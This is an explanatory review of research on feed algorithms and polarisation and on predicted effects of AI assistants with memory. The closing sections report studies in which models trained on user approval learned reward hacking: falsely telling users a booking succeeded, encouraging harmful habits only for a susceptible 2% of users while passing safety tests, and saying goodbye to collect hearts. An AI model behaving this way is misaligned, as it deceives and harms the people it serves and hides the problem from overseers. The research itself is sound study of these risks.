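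Compared with the latest tweets, the algorithm's tweets were more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, both by 0.24 SD. They expressed more anger (0.47 SD) and made readers angrier (0.27 SD). They also made readers feel worse about the opposing side (0.17 SD). Readers reported these reactions to single tweets straight after reading them, and the study did not test whether the reactions lasted.

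For each tweet, users also said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. They rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall (0.06 SD) but its political tweets lower (0.18 SD). Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm increased time on the platform, so engagement and stated preferences conflicted for politics.

Milli and colleagues then reordered each user's twenty or so tweets by what the user had asked for. The reordered tweets were less angry, less partisan and less hostile. But the drop in partisanship and hostility came almost entirely from showing fewer tweets from the opposing side and less hostility towards the user's own side. Hostility towards the user's opponents stayed about the same. A feed that followed people's stated wishes might therefore be calmer but show less from the other side. The test could not show whether users would have welcomed more civil posts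 from the other side, because there were only about twenty tweets to choose from, half of them selected for engagement.

A 2026 study, *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, suggests how such a mismatch could reinforce itself. It found that X amplifies posts that conflict with many users' values, particularly those of Democrats. Democrats often reply to such posts to argue with them, and the algorithm may respond by showing them more. X's ranking formula gives heavy weight to predicted replies, which would favour such a loop. The study's data are consistent with this explanation, but nobody has yet tested it in an experiment.

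### Experiments with less or more like-minded content

Audits can't measure lasting effects on people, so researchers have also changed feeds and surveyed the users afterwards. The largest of these experiments took place on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election, and the results appeared in 2023. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* describes an experiment with 23,377 people, in which researchers cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for some users. Those users saw more from the other side and less uncivil language, but the researchers found no measurable effect on any of eight attitudes, including affective polarisation (hostility towards the opposing party), ideological extremity and belief in false claims.

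In a companion study, Guess and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. People used the platforms less and saw a different mix of political content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change.

Liu and colleagues tried the opposite change, making recommendations more one-sided. They built a copy of YouTube and recruited 8,883 Americans for four experiments on gun control or the minimum wage. In the first three, participants watched up to five videos, choosing each new one from four recommendations. A "balanced" system offered two videos on each side of the issue, and a "slanted" one offered three on the same side as the previous video and one on the opposite side. Sessions lasted 23 minutes on average.

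Slanted recommendations changed what people watched. The share of videos on their own side rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and 12 among conservatives. Choosing videos at random would have produced a rise of about 12 points, so the change in which videos were offered is enough to explain these increases. Policy opinions moved much less. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the only detectable effects were shifts of 0.03 among conservatives and 0.05 among moderates who had started with a conservative video. Both shifts occurred in one experiment on the minimum wage, and neither appeared in the other two experiments.

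The fourth experiment tested the "rabbit hole", in which each video is more extreme than the last. Participants watched fixed sequences of videos. Those whose videos grew more extreme did not end up with different opinions from those whose videos stayed at one level. But moderates who watched conservative sequences became somewhat more conservative than those who watched liberal ones, so the experiment could detect persuasion. This makes the lack of a rabbit-hole effect more informative.

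### An experiment with hostile posts

Hostile content seems to affect people's feelings more than content that is only one-sided. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues tested the effect of hostile content in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), which *Science* published in November 2025 as *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 US users of X installed a browser extension that could reorder their feeds. A language model marked political posts as hostile if they expressed at least four of eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party, support for undemocratic practices or support for political violence. Feeds stayed normal for the first three days. Over the next seven, the extension moved hostile posts down for some users and added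 them for others, while control groups kept their usual feeds.

Moving hostile posts down cut exposure to them by 91%. On a 100-point scale, users in this group ended the study feeling 2.1 points warmer towards the opposing party than the control group. Adding hostile posts raised exposure by 23% and made people 2.5 points colder. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the long-run rise in hostility between American parties. That comparison makes a small shift sound large, and the 95% confidence intervals extend down to 0.15 and 0.17 points, so the true effects could be close to zero.

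In surveys placed within the feed, anger fell by about 5 points out of 100 in the first group and rose by about the same amount in the second. Sadness changed by about 4 points in the same directions. The survey after the experiment found no significant difference in emotions, so these effects were probably brief. Neither change to the feed had a measurable effect on visits, reposts or likes, which suggests that X could show fewer hostile posts without losing much engagement.

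In a reaction published by Science Media Centre Spain, an expert argues that the study helps reconcile earlier results, because changing the ideological mix of a feed often does little, while targeting animosity has a measurable effect. The expert also warns against generalising from an experiment with politically active users in a heated election season. The study shows how hostile posts affect people, but blaming X's algorithm would require comparing it with a feed that X might plausibly have used instead.

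### Turning X's algorithm on and off

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. In 2023, X let users choose between an algorithmic feed and a chronological one. The researchers paid 4,965 active US users to use one of the two, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. About three-quarters had been using the algorithmic feed and the rest the chronological one, so the experiment tested both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.

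Turning the algorithm on moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 SD. For example, 25.2% of people who switched to the algorithm thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who stayed with the chronological feed. Turning the algorithm off changed the same overall measure by only 0.02 SD, indistinguishable from zero. Neither switch had a detectable effect on party loyalty or affective polarisation.

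The asymmetry probably arises because the algorithm changes whom people follow. It showed more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organisations, and people who switched to it began to follow more conservative activists. Posts from those accounts also appear in a chronological feed. In the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm, the share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. Someone who turns the algorithm off after years of use may therefore keep seeing much of what it introduced. This could explain why Guess and colleagues found no political effect when they turned off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram.

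X's algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts for Democrats as well as for Republicans and Independents, so it did not simply create a filter bubble in which each side sees more of its own views. Opinions seem to have shifted mainly among Republicans and Independents, though the sample was too small to be sure that the groups differed. The algorithm seems to have acted more like a newspaper changing its editorial line than a loop that amplifies each reader's tastes, although users' new follows then personalized the change.

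The main experiments and audits separate the three outcomes as follows:

| Study | Sample and length | Exposure | Feeling | Belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosseinmardi and colleagues | 125 viewing histories of 120 videos each | Less partisan than users' own choices | Not measured | Not measured |
| Milli and colleagues | 806 users, about 20 tweets each | 0.24 SD more partisan and more hostile | 0.17 SD worse towards the opposing side | Not measured |
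| *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* | 23,377 users during the 2020 election | Like-minded content cut by a third | No measurable effect | No measurable effect |
| Liu and colleagues | 8,883 recruits, sessions of about 23 minutes | 6 to 12 points more videos from own side | No consistent effect | Mostly none; at most 0.05 on a 0–1 scale |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 users, 7 days of changed feeds | Hostile posts down 91% or up 23% | 2.1 points warmer or 2.5 colder, out of 100 | Not a main outcome |
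| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 users, 7 weeks | More activists, fewer news organisations | No detectable effect | 0.12 SD more conservative when turned on, no change when turned off |

### Self-selection

The people in these studies had already chosen whom to follow and what to watch, and those choices could also explain much of what critics blame on algorithms. Milli and colleagues note that viewers often reach extreme YouTube channels through subscriptions and links on other sites. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being*, a field experiment, makes the same point about surveys that link heavy social media use to anxiety or polarisation, since anxious or partisan people may use it more. As its title indicates, knowledge and well-being moved in opposite directions, which is a reason to measure outcomes separately.

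Random assignment removes this problem only for what researchers assign. Gauthier and colleagues assigned the feed at random, but users had chosen their original feed. Those who started on the chronological feed were older, more often white and more often college-educated. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry. But people who seek out a chronological feed may also differ in ways that were not recorded in any survey, such as wanting more control over what they read, and so may react differently to an algorithm.

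Recommendation algorithms influence which accounts users choose to follow. A person may follow an account because a feed recommended it, and an audit years later would count posts from that account as the user's own choice. Comparing an algorithmic feed with posts from followed accounts can therefore understate the algorithm's total effect.

### What short null results leave open

A null result rules out only effects above a certain size, over the period of the study, in the people studied. Liu and colleagues could reliably detect average shifts of 0.02 to 0.04 on their scale from 0 to 1. If each session moved opinions by 0.001 and the change never faded, a study of a single session would not detect it, but after fifty sessions the total shift would be 0.05.

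A small average effect can also include large effects on a susceptible minority. If one viewer in a hundred moved by half the scale and nobody else moved, the average would shift by only 0.005. Paul reports in *YouTube's extremist rabbit holes are deep but narrow* that about 247 million Americans regularly use YouTube, so one user in a thousand would be about 247,000 people. Researchers quoted in the article warn that even low levels of amplification can do damage on a platform that large.

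Society-wide effects are harder still to test. If a platform rewards angry posts, people who want an audience may write more of them, and everyone sees those posts, including an experiment's control group. Randomly assigning individual users can't detect a change that reaches both groups equally. Experiments that pay people to leave Facebook have found some political effects, as Gauthier and colleagues point out, but leaving also removes friends' posts and advertisements, so researchers can't attribute the effects to the recommender.

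The null results are still informative. Liu and colleagues reviewed ten years of comparable experiments in one journal and found that the typical exposure to a persuasive message lasted 101 seconds, often with clear effects. Their own participants watched for far longer. If slanted recommendations turned large numbers of ordinary viewers into extremists, the experiments should have shown some sign of it. Slow, rare or society-wide effects have not been ruled out, partly because they are so difficult to test, and claims about them need separate evidence. Liu and colleagues think their samples were already close to the largest that researchers can recruit for such time-consuming studies.

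### Why results on diversity conflict

Outside politics, the main question about exposure is whether recommenders narrow what people consume. Some studies find that they narrow individuals' choices. Others find that they broaden each person's choices while concentrating the market on fewer items. This can happen when a feed introduces many people to the same new thing, such as a thousand runners to one ultramarathon channel.

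In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) trace much of the conflict to the choice of comparison. They simulated shoppers and music listeners, starting from real Amazon purchases and Last.fm listening records. At each step, a simulated user takes an item from the recommender's list with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses independently. The recommender periodically retrains on these choices. The researchers tested several kinds of recommender and a range of adoption rates.

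When the researchers held the adoption rate fixed and followed users over time, individual diversity fell under every recommender and in both datasets. At the end of the simulations, however, users with higher adoption rates could still have more varied consumption than those with lower rates, so a comparison made only at that point could suggest that recommenders broaden taste. Suppose heavy users of recommendations go from a diversity score of 70 to 60, and light users from 60 to 50. Both groups have narrowed by ten points, but the heavy users still score ten points higher.

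The simulation's users are simpler than real ones. When they choose independently, 40% of the items they consider come from their own past favourites and another 40% from items popular with everyone, so habit and popularity may account for some of the narrowing. The study therefore can't establish how much real recommenders narrow taste. It does give good reason to distrust a measurement taken at a single point in time, whether it shows broadening or narrowing.

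### Has any study shown recommenders changing preferences?

In 2021, an Effective Altruism Forum post by zdgroff questioned Russell's claim about predictable users and asked for empirical evidence, which zdgroff doubted existed. The post distinguished between information and preferences, and applied that distinction to news media as well. Ozzie Gooen replied in the comments that the two are hard to separate. When people disagree about abortion, for instance, it is hard to tell how much of the disagreement is about facts and how much is about values. Gooen added that repeated exposure is plausible on YouTube, because people spend a long time there and get recommendations from the same few clusters of videos.

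The experiment on X is now the strongest evidence that recommenders change people. It randomly assigned people to a real algorithm and found changes in both their political opinions and the accounts they chose to follow. The policy measure is especially relevant because people ranked the issues they thought the government should deal with first, which is closer to a preference than to a factual belief.

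These results could all hold without any change in preferences. Someone who learns of an activist's account and follows it may have had the same tastes all along, just as Ruth might always have enjoyed ultramarathon videos if she had known about them. Someone who reads more about crime may rank it higher because it now seems more common, without caring about it any more than before. The lack of change in party loyalty fits this reading, although seven weeks is a short time for a political identity to change.

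Removing the feed would help distinguish the two readings. If the feed changed people's views by giving them information, the change should fade as they hear other accounts of the same issues, but if it changed their tastes, they should seek out similar content elsewhere. zdgroff proposed a related experiment that would expose only one of two groups to a recommender, then put both in the same environment to see whether the exposed group had become more predictable.

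The evidence so far suggests that feeds can change what people see, briefly change how they feel and, in at least one case, change what they think about current politics. The experiments did not test whether people's tastes had changed after the feed was removed, or whether changing those tastes helped the algorithm meet its objective.

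## What was predicted for assistants with memory

Researchers used feeds as a guide to assistants even though the evidence on feeds was mixed. OpenAI began testing memory in February 2024, and within three months two long papers had described how personalised assistants might affect their users. Both drew on research into recommenders and social media. Later writers made further predictions, some with much more confidence. These claims can be grouped into six predictions, any of which could be right even if the others are wrong.

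### Who predicted what, and how firmly

Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) made mostly conditional predictions in *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a book-length report from Google DeepMind. They warned that if an assistant knows only what people choose in the moment, it may satisfy their short-term wishes at the expense of their long-term well-being. They thought this was most likely where a company has commercial reasons to gratify users quickly.

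Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024), in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*, made personalisation itself their subject. An ordinary language model gives each possible next word a probability that depends on the words so far. In what they call personalised alignment, the probability also depends on the user, U:

p(next word | words so far, U)

Assistant memory fits this formula because a note about Ruth's shoes changes what the model writes later. Retraining a copy of the model on Ruth's ratings also fits, and would be much more like a recommender's feedback loop.

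Kirk and colleagues list nine benefits and eleven risks and decline to rank them by probability or severity. They point out that benefits and risks are often closely connected, since an assistant may cause over-dependence because it is particularly useful. They also propose three tiers of bounds. The law forbids some uses, such as generating child abuse material. Each company adds its own limits, and within those limits users may freely adapt the assistant, including its style and what it remembers. These tiers mostly govern content. An assistant that flattered Ruth or stopped mentioning cushioned shoes would break no law and probably no content policy. Much of what people feared from memory would therefore happen where users may adapt the assistant freely.

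Other writers made predictions without conditions. Around the launch of Apple Intelligence in October 2024, the biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu predicted in *AI Will Turn Our Lives into The Truman Show*, published in Scientific American, that each person would end up in a private filter bubble. They wrote that society would then lose the shared understanding it needs to make decisions.

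In May 2025, a month after ChatGPT began drawing on all of a paying user's past chats, the Center for Democracy and Technology, a US nonprofit, published a brief on personalisation, *It's (Getting) Personal*. Sampson and Bogen (2025) expect assistants to change from general tools into products that infer what users want, much as online platforms moved from information retrieval to recommendation. Miranda Bogen, who had earlier worked on AI policy at Meta, developed the argument in a 2025 essay, *Personalized AI is rerunning the worst part of social media's playbook*. Bogen grants that AI may not be social media but thinks memory's impact could be "even more far-reaching". Bogen cites the precedent of video recommendations, which the essay claims led users towards increasingly extreme ideas, though audits of YouTube only partly support this claim.

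Li, Jiang and Liu are the most careful about what the comparison can establish. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (October 2026), they use social media to identify mechanisms to investigate, and say that it does not prove assistants will have the same effects.

### Why an assistant's loop might be tighter

Li and colleagues describe feeds and assistants using the same cycle, from observing the user to updating the system. They ask a question about each step, such as whether adaptation broadens or narrows a person's options. They suggest that four features of assistants may tighten the feedback loop, meaning that the system's next output depends more closely on what it has just observed.

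Generation lets the system write something new. If Ruth objects that cushioned shoes feel clumsy, an assistant can answer the objection, whereas a feed can only find another video. Semantic inference lets it use the meaning of what she says. A skipped video doesn't reveal why she skipped it, but in a chat she may explain that she doesn't want to disappoint the friend who recommended the barefoot shoes. An assistant could use that to advise her better or to find an argument she will accept. Persistent memory carries both useful facts and mistaken assumptions into later chats. Universality means people use one assistant in many parts of life, so an inference from Ruth's running could affect advice about her job. Assistants may eventually observe more than people type. ITIF's *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (2026) describes wearable systems that can record sights and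 sounds throughout the day.

Generation and semantic inference strengthen the feedback loop even within a single chat, so switching memory off would remove only part of their effect. They can also weaken the loop. Ruth can tell an assistant in one sentence that she has given up barefoot running, whereas the bots on YouTube had to watch dozens of videos before the sidebar stopped recommending videos about an old interest.

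Li and colleagues' main example is an invented user who keeps asking whether a disagreement proves that other people can't be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the user's distress, offers a plausible interpretation and breaks no rule. Over many sessions, though, the assistant may learn which explanations the user accepts and gradually make the alternatives harder to consider. A safety test that grades single answers would miss this, a blind spot the researchers call "trajectory neglect". They recommend tests that vary the order in which users reveal information, the pauses between sessions and the memory settings. They add that simulated users can reveal patterns in a model's behaviour, but only studies of people can show whether anyone becomes distressed or dependent.

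### What each prediction took from recommenders

Feeds that rank by engagement show people what they click on, which may differ from what they would choose on reflection. Gabriel and colleagues see the same danger in assistants that learn from human preferences. The approval prediction is that training on user reactions will make assistants favour pleasing answers over good ones. The evidence from feeds is fairly sound, since users in Milli and colleagues' study of Twitter said they wanted the algorithm's political tweets less than those in the chronological feed. But the prediction concerns only training, so it could come true in an assistant with no memory.

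The agreement prediction is that stored information about a user will make an assistant agree with that user more. It draws less on recommender systems than the other predictions do. Both 2024 papers start from research on language models that repeated the views in users' prompts. Kirk and colleagues connect this with studies of social media feeds that favour posts the user already agrees with. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI Companion Piece*, a 2025 reply to Bogen, likewise expects even helpful uses of memory to increase sycophancy. Extending the findings from prompts to memory was an inference. A note gives the model more of the user's opinions to echo, but it may also record facts that count against those opinions, such as Ruth's sore calf.

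The prediction that stored information will narrow the range of options and viewpoints an assistant offers comes directly from the idea of the filter bubble. Kirk and colleagues cite the "missing ratings" problem, which arises because a recommender has ratings only for items that people have come across and chosen to rate. They also cite research on how individual tastes become more uniform over time. Sampson and Bogen describe how a single stereotyped inference could narrow options without a feedback loop. An assistant that detects a user's limited English may helpfully simplify its explanations but also suggest fewer professions on the same evidence. Studies disagree about whether recommenders narrow or broaden what people consume, so the precedent was less certain than it appeared in the forecasts.

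The belief-shift prediction is that repeated personalised exchanges will change users' preferences or opinions. Gabriel and colleagues cite Jiang and colleagues' result on degenerate feedback loops, which comes from simulated users whose interests are assumed to change with every click. Gabriel and colleagues' more practical worry is that when a system keeps optimising, it becomes hard to tell whether it is learning what people want or steering them. They mention an experiment in which people succeeded as often with a deliberately worsened search engine as with the original because they changed how they searched, which success rates alone would not have shown.

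Li and colleagues rely on a theory of "reinforcing spirals", in which people choose media that suit their views, the media change those views, and the changed views guide the next choice. The spiral need not escalate under this theory. Bogen considers a different mechanism, in which a company deliberately uses personal data to push sponsored products or favoured political views. This mechanism would need no feedback loop, and evidence for one mechanism would not be evidence for the other.

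The dependence prediction is that memory will make users feel closer to the assistant, rely on it more and use it more. Kirk and colleagues compare this to excessive use of social media, where feeds maximise time on the platform to sell advertising. Gabriel and colleagues are more concerned with attachment. People usually form close relationships through long, repeated contact, and an assistant that remembers earlier chats offers a similar continuity. If it also agrees with everything, users may come to prefer its company to that of friends who sometimes object. Gabriel and colleagues consider limiting memory as one remedy, but recognise that this would make the assistant less useful. Bogen concentrates on lock-in. Language models are fairly interchangeable, so a company can use stored history to discourage customers from leaving, and this might keep even those who feel no attachment to the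 assistant.

The vulnerable-user prediction is that harm will fall mainly on a susceptible minority and that averages will hide it. Li and colleagues cite a study of adolescents in which social media use was associated with better momentary well-being for some, worse for others, and little or no difference for the rest, though the study could not establish causes. In her introduction to Bogen's essay, Helen Toner recalls reports that Facebook identified moments when users felt worthless and sold that information to advertisers. Gabriel and colleagues name lonely people and children as possible risk groups but admit that they have no clear definition of vulnerability. Without one, the prediction is nearly impossible to refute, because someone can always propose another subgroup after a null result.

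The proponents mostly did not say what would prove them wrong. The last column of this table supplies a test for each prediction:

| Prediction | Mechanism | Main proponents | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval | Training raises a score based on user reactions, and people react well to pleasing answers | Gabriel and colleagues; Li and colleagues | Giving user reactions more weight in training produces no more answers that please but are wrong or unsound |
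| Agreement | The model reads the user's stored views or traits and echoes them | Kirk and colleagues; Mowshowitz | The same model endorses a user's mistaken claims equally often with that user's notes, with unrelated notes and with none |
| Narrowing | Past tastes or stereotypes determine which options the model mentions | Kirk and colleagues; Bergstrom and Ogbunu; Sampson and Bogen | With stored information, the model offers as many suitable options and opposing views as without it |
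| Belief-shift | Answers influence the user's views, and later answers adapt to the changed views | Gabriel and colleagues; Li and colleagues | After weeks of use, people randomly assigned to personalised chats hold the same views as people assigned to unpersonalised ones |
| Dependence | Continuity builds attachment, convenience builds reliance, and stored history makes leaving costly | Kirk and colleagues; Gabriel and colleagues; Bogen | People randomly assigned to have memory feel no closer to the assistant, use it no more and manage equally well without it |
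| Vulnerable-user | The same behaviour affects people differently, depending on their traits and circumstances | Gabriel and colleagues; Li and colleagues | Groups named in advance fare no worse than other users, and severe outcomes are no more common with memory than without it |

Results in the other direction need interpretation. An assistant that agrees with Ruth about which shoes look best is not being sycophantic, because the answer depends on her taste. A shorter list of suggestions may leave out only shoes that don't come in her size. People might use the assistant more because they have become dependent on it or because it has become more helpful, so a trial would also have to measure what they give up to use it.

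### The counter-forecasts

Every's *AI Can Fix Social Media's Original Sin* (2025) compares social media to a diner where a customer orders an omelette and gets cake, because the waiter saw them looking at it. The essay suggests that AI could act on what people say they want instead of what they click. The philosopher Seth Lazar's *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024) had made a fuller version of this case a year earlier. It imagines "attention guardians", agents that choose what a person sees online after discussing that person's values with them. Ruth could tell hers to keep including physiotherapists who disagree with barefoot running, even if she never clicks on them.

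What people say they want may still differ from what they would want on reflection. Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used*, define considered preferences as the choices people would make with adequate information, more options and enough self-control. If Ruth is worried and asks to be told that her shoes are fine, she is stating a preference, but hardly a considered one. Kirk and colleagues expect explicit feedback ratings to reinforce selection bias more than implicit signals do. When Milli and colleagues reordered tweets by users' stated preferences, the feed was calmer but contained fewer tweets from the other side.

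Lazar and colleagues go on to propose that agents replace engagement ranking altogether. Their design has four parts:

- a description of the user's preferences and relevant social values, which the user can read and correct;
- a record of what the user has already seen, including how varied it was;
- a way of finding new items, possibly by browsing the web;
- a model that uses all of this to rank the items.

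The model can interpret a video's content directly, so it does not need to compare Ruth's clicks with those of millions of other users. A small developer could therefore run such an agent outside the big platforms. The researchers cite, as evidence that this could work, a study in which written preference profiles performed about as well as matrix factorisation.

The record of past items is a form of memory, and here it would counter narrowing. An agent could see that most of last month's videos were about barefoot running and look for something else. Lazar and colleagues consider fears of filter bubbles exaggerated because people can already isolate themselves this way and most don't. That argument applies better to people's choice of sources than to an assistant that leaves out options without the user knowing. They also concede that if only the existing platforms develop these agents,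 the agents will probably inherit the old incentives. Their paper therefore describes what someone could build rather than predicting what companies will build.

Another reason for optimism is that subscriptions reward usefulness. Suppose Ruth pays $20 a month and each chat costs the company 5 cents to run. The company keeps $15 if she has 100 chats and only $5 if she has 300, so it earns more by satisfying her in fewer chats. If the assistant were free and earned 8 cents a chat from advertising, each additional chat would add 3 cents of profit.

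Sampson and Bogen doubt that subscriptions remove the problem, because companies still need customers to renew. They write that products that use heavy personalisation to keep subscribers can, in extreme cases, become addictive. The formal models of recommenders support their doubt, since a company that chose between versions of its assistant by renewal rate would be selecting for effects that build up over many chats. Lazar compares having a long-standing AI companion that a company hosts by subscription to having a beloved pet held hostage.

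Mowshowitz expects companies to use personalisation much as social media did, "only more so", but he is less worried about lock-in. Leaving a social network means leaving the people on it, whereas Ruth could change assistants without persuading her friends to move, or keep hers and reset its memory. He expects the harms to grow gradually and thinks companies can probably fix them once they become clear. He notes that switching would become harder if assistants learned about users in some opaque way instead of keeping a list that people can copy.

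### What the analogy left out

A feed affects the people who make posts as well as those who read them, because creators learn which posts rank well. Assistants have no close equivalent to this effect because they write their own answers. Users can also check some of an assistant's advice against results. If Ruth's calf still hurts after three weeks of stretching, she has a reason to distrust the assistant's explanation, whereas a video feed seldom gives her a claim she could test this way. Advice about a quarrel with a friend is harder to check, so flattery could go unnoticed for longer.

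Recommenders led people to expect that each user would end up in a separate bubble. The most important fact these predictions omitted is that an assistant's users all talk to the same model or to one of a few. Kirk and colleagues regard this sameness as the problem that personalisation might solve. They report that developers typically relied on feedback from fewer than 100 people to decide how a model should behave towards everyone. They also mention a system that prioritised Western customs when asked what a wedding looks like.

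Memory could therefore narrow one person's options while increasing variety across the population. Suppose ten runners ask which shoes to buy. Without memory, the assistant recommends the same two models to all of them. With memory, it recommends just one model to each runner, but a different one each time. Each runner's options have fallen from two to one, while the range across the group has grown from two to ten. A study that counted only the options each person received would miss the increase in variety across the group.

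If memory has little effect, the shared model's tendencies will mostly determine the advice, and millions of people will get similar answers. Any influence on their opinions would push them in the same direction, as X's algorithm did, instead of amplifying each person's existing views. Comparing the answers one user gets with memory on and off could not detect this influence, because the same model writes both.

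## Training assistants on user approval: experiments and the GPT-4o incident

The approval prediction is that training on user reactions will make assistants favour pleasing answers over good ones. It concerns training rather than memory. The main evidence comes from an experiment with simulated users, a live trial at Meta and a ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew within days.

### What developers reward

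OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains ChatGPT's models. A model first learns to imitate good example answers. It then writes its own answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. When choosing the signals, OpenAI considers whether answers are correct, helpful and safe, whether users like them, and whether they follow the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave.

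User approval is therefore one of several training signals, and its effect depends on its weight. Suppose Ruth asks about her barefoot shoes and the model drafts two answers. The first mentions her sore calf and suggests a rest from the shoes. It scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for her likely approval. The second congratulates her on her choice and scores 0.6 and 0.9. The second answer gets the higher overall score once approval has more than a third of the total weight, even if nobody at the company wants the model to flatter people. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI later blamed a change in the balance of its signals for a real failure of this kind.

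### Simulated users and the susceptible 2%

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) demonstrated early on what can happen when approval is nearly the whole reward. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that had already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to users simulated by another language model, who gave its replies a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings and used the new version in the next round. They point out that developers of recommender systems have long worked this way, either by retraining on live data or by using simulated users.

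The conversations covered personal problems, travel and other bookings, decisions about risky behaviour, and politics. At first, every simulated user gave feedback that rewarded bad answers in some way. Within a few rounds, harmful behaviour appeared or increased in all four settings. In the booking conversations, for example, the software failed without the user seeing it, and users tended to react badly when told of an error. The model learned to say that the booking had succeeded, or to steer the user away from booking.

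Any user might reward a false booking confirmation, because users can't see the error, but far fewer would reward a chatbot for encouraging a habit that harms them. The researchers therefore repeated the personal-problem conversations with a mixed population, in which as few as 2% of users gave exploitable feedback and the rest preferred sound advice. Background text at the start of each conversation hinted at the user's character. The trained model behaved harmfully with the susceptible 2% and appropriately with nearly everyone else, even when the background text did not describe the susceptible users as gullible.

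A made-up example shows why training would find so small a group. Of 100 users, two are susceptible. They like sound advice 30% of the time and harmful encouragement 90% of the time. The other 98 like sound advice 60% of the time and encouragement 10% of the time. On average:

| Policy | Thumbs-up from 100 users |
|---|---|
| Sound advice for everyone | 59.4 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 11.6 |
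| Encouragement for the two susceptible users only | 60.6 |

Targeting raises the total by only 2%. But training scores each conversation separately, and encouragement triples the chance of a thumbs-up in conversations with susceptible users. If the text contains some clue about which users are susceptible, training can reinforce encouragement for them and sound advice for everyone else.

Approval training and memory could make each other's effects worse, because the clues in the experiment were in the model's context, where products also insert their notes about a user. Without such clues, a model trained on approval can target a person only on the basis of the current chat. Williams and colleagues add that paid raters are harder to exploit than users, because the model usually knows nothing about the rater who will score its answer. They also mention that, through ChatGPT's memory function,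 people might deliberately or accidentally train a model to behave harmfully only with someone who has their profile. They did not test a memory system.

Standard safety tests mostly failed to detect the problem. Even models trained only on exploitable users often scored about the same as the original model on public tests of sycophancy and toxicity. When only 2% of users were exploitable, the scores no longer differed from the original's. Adding standard safety data to the training data, up to 75% of the total, improved test scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Using a second model to remove bad conversations from the training data worked better in some settings, but in the booking conversations the trained model switched from lying about success to subtler attempts to put the user off. Larger models, up to 27 billion parameters, also learned harmful behaviour.

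The harmful behaviour did not require the long-horizon incentive described in formal models of recommenders, since it appeared in conversations of one or two turns. With horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harmful behaviour did not increase significantly.

The experiment's main weakness is that it used simulated users, and the researchers decided what the susceptible ones would reward. They concede that their simulation of decisions about risky behaviour is unrealistic. The result therefore shows only that training on approval can single out a small minority of users if they give this kind of feedback and the context helps to identify them. For evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues cite Wen and colleagues, who found that training on human ratings can lead models to mislead raters about factual and coding questions. That finding supports the general mechanism,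 but not the claim that training can single out susceptible users.

### Hearts as a reward at Meta

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues at Meta (2025) ran the closest thing to a real-world test. They trained models on reactions from users of the company's Meta AI chatbot, who can press and hold a reply to give it a heart. They say they took inspiration from recommender systems.

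They chose hearts over thumbs partly because hearts were more strongly linked to return visits. When the share of hearts on a user's first day was 10 percentage points higher, the odds that the user would still be active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. These are correlations, and people who already like a product may both give more hearts and come back more often.

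Users give a heart to about one reply in a thousand. The researchers collected a million replies, 100,000 of them with hearts, and trained a reward model to predict the chance of a heart from the reply and up to ten preceding turns. If 2% of Meta's users were susceptible in Williams and colleagues' sense and gave hearts at the usual rate, about 2,000 of those hearts would come from them. It is unknown whether a model could learn to target these users from so few hearts.

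The team then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that differed only in the weight given to hearts. Separate reward models scored helpfulness and safety, which had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 in all three versions. Meta randomly assigned users to the versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
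|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Because hearts are rare, the 28% increase amounts to 28 more hearts per 100,000 replies. The increase for the middle version was barely statistically significant.

The replies became more cheerful and gained exclamation marks, but their length hardly changed. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. The "bye" column shows a side effect. People often give a heart to a friendly farewell, so a message containing "bye" was about twice as likely as the average message to receive one. The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye mid-conversation or repeatedly. Han and colleagues call this reward hacking, which means raising the score through a superficial feature instead of doing the job better.

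A system rewarded for viewing time would be unlikely to learn to end the session. Both models trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Rewarding approval can therefore teach an assistant different behavior than rewarding engagement, at least within a chat, although recommender platforms often use likes and viewing time together.

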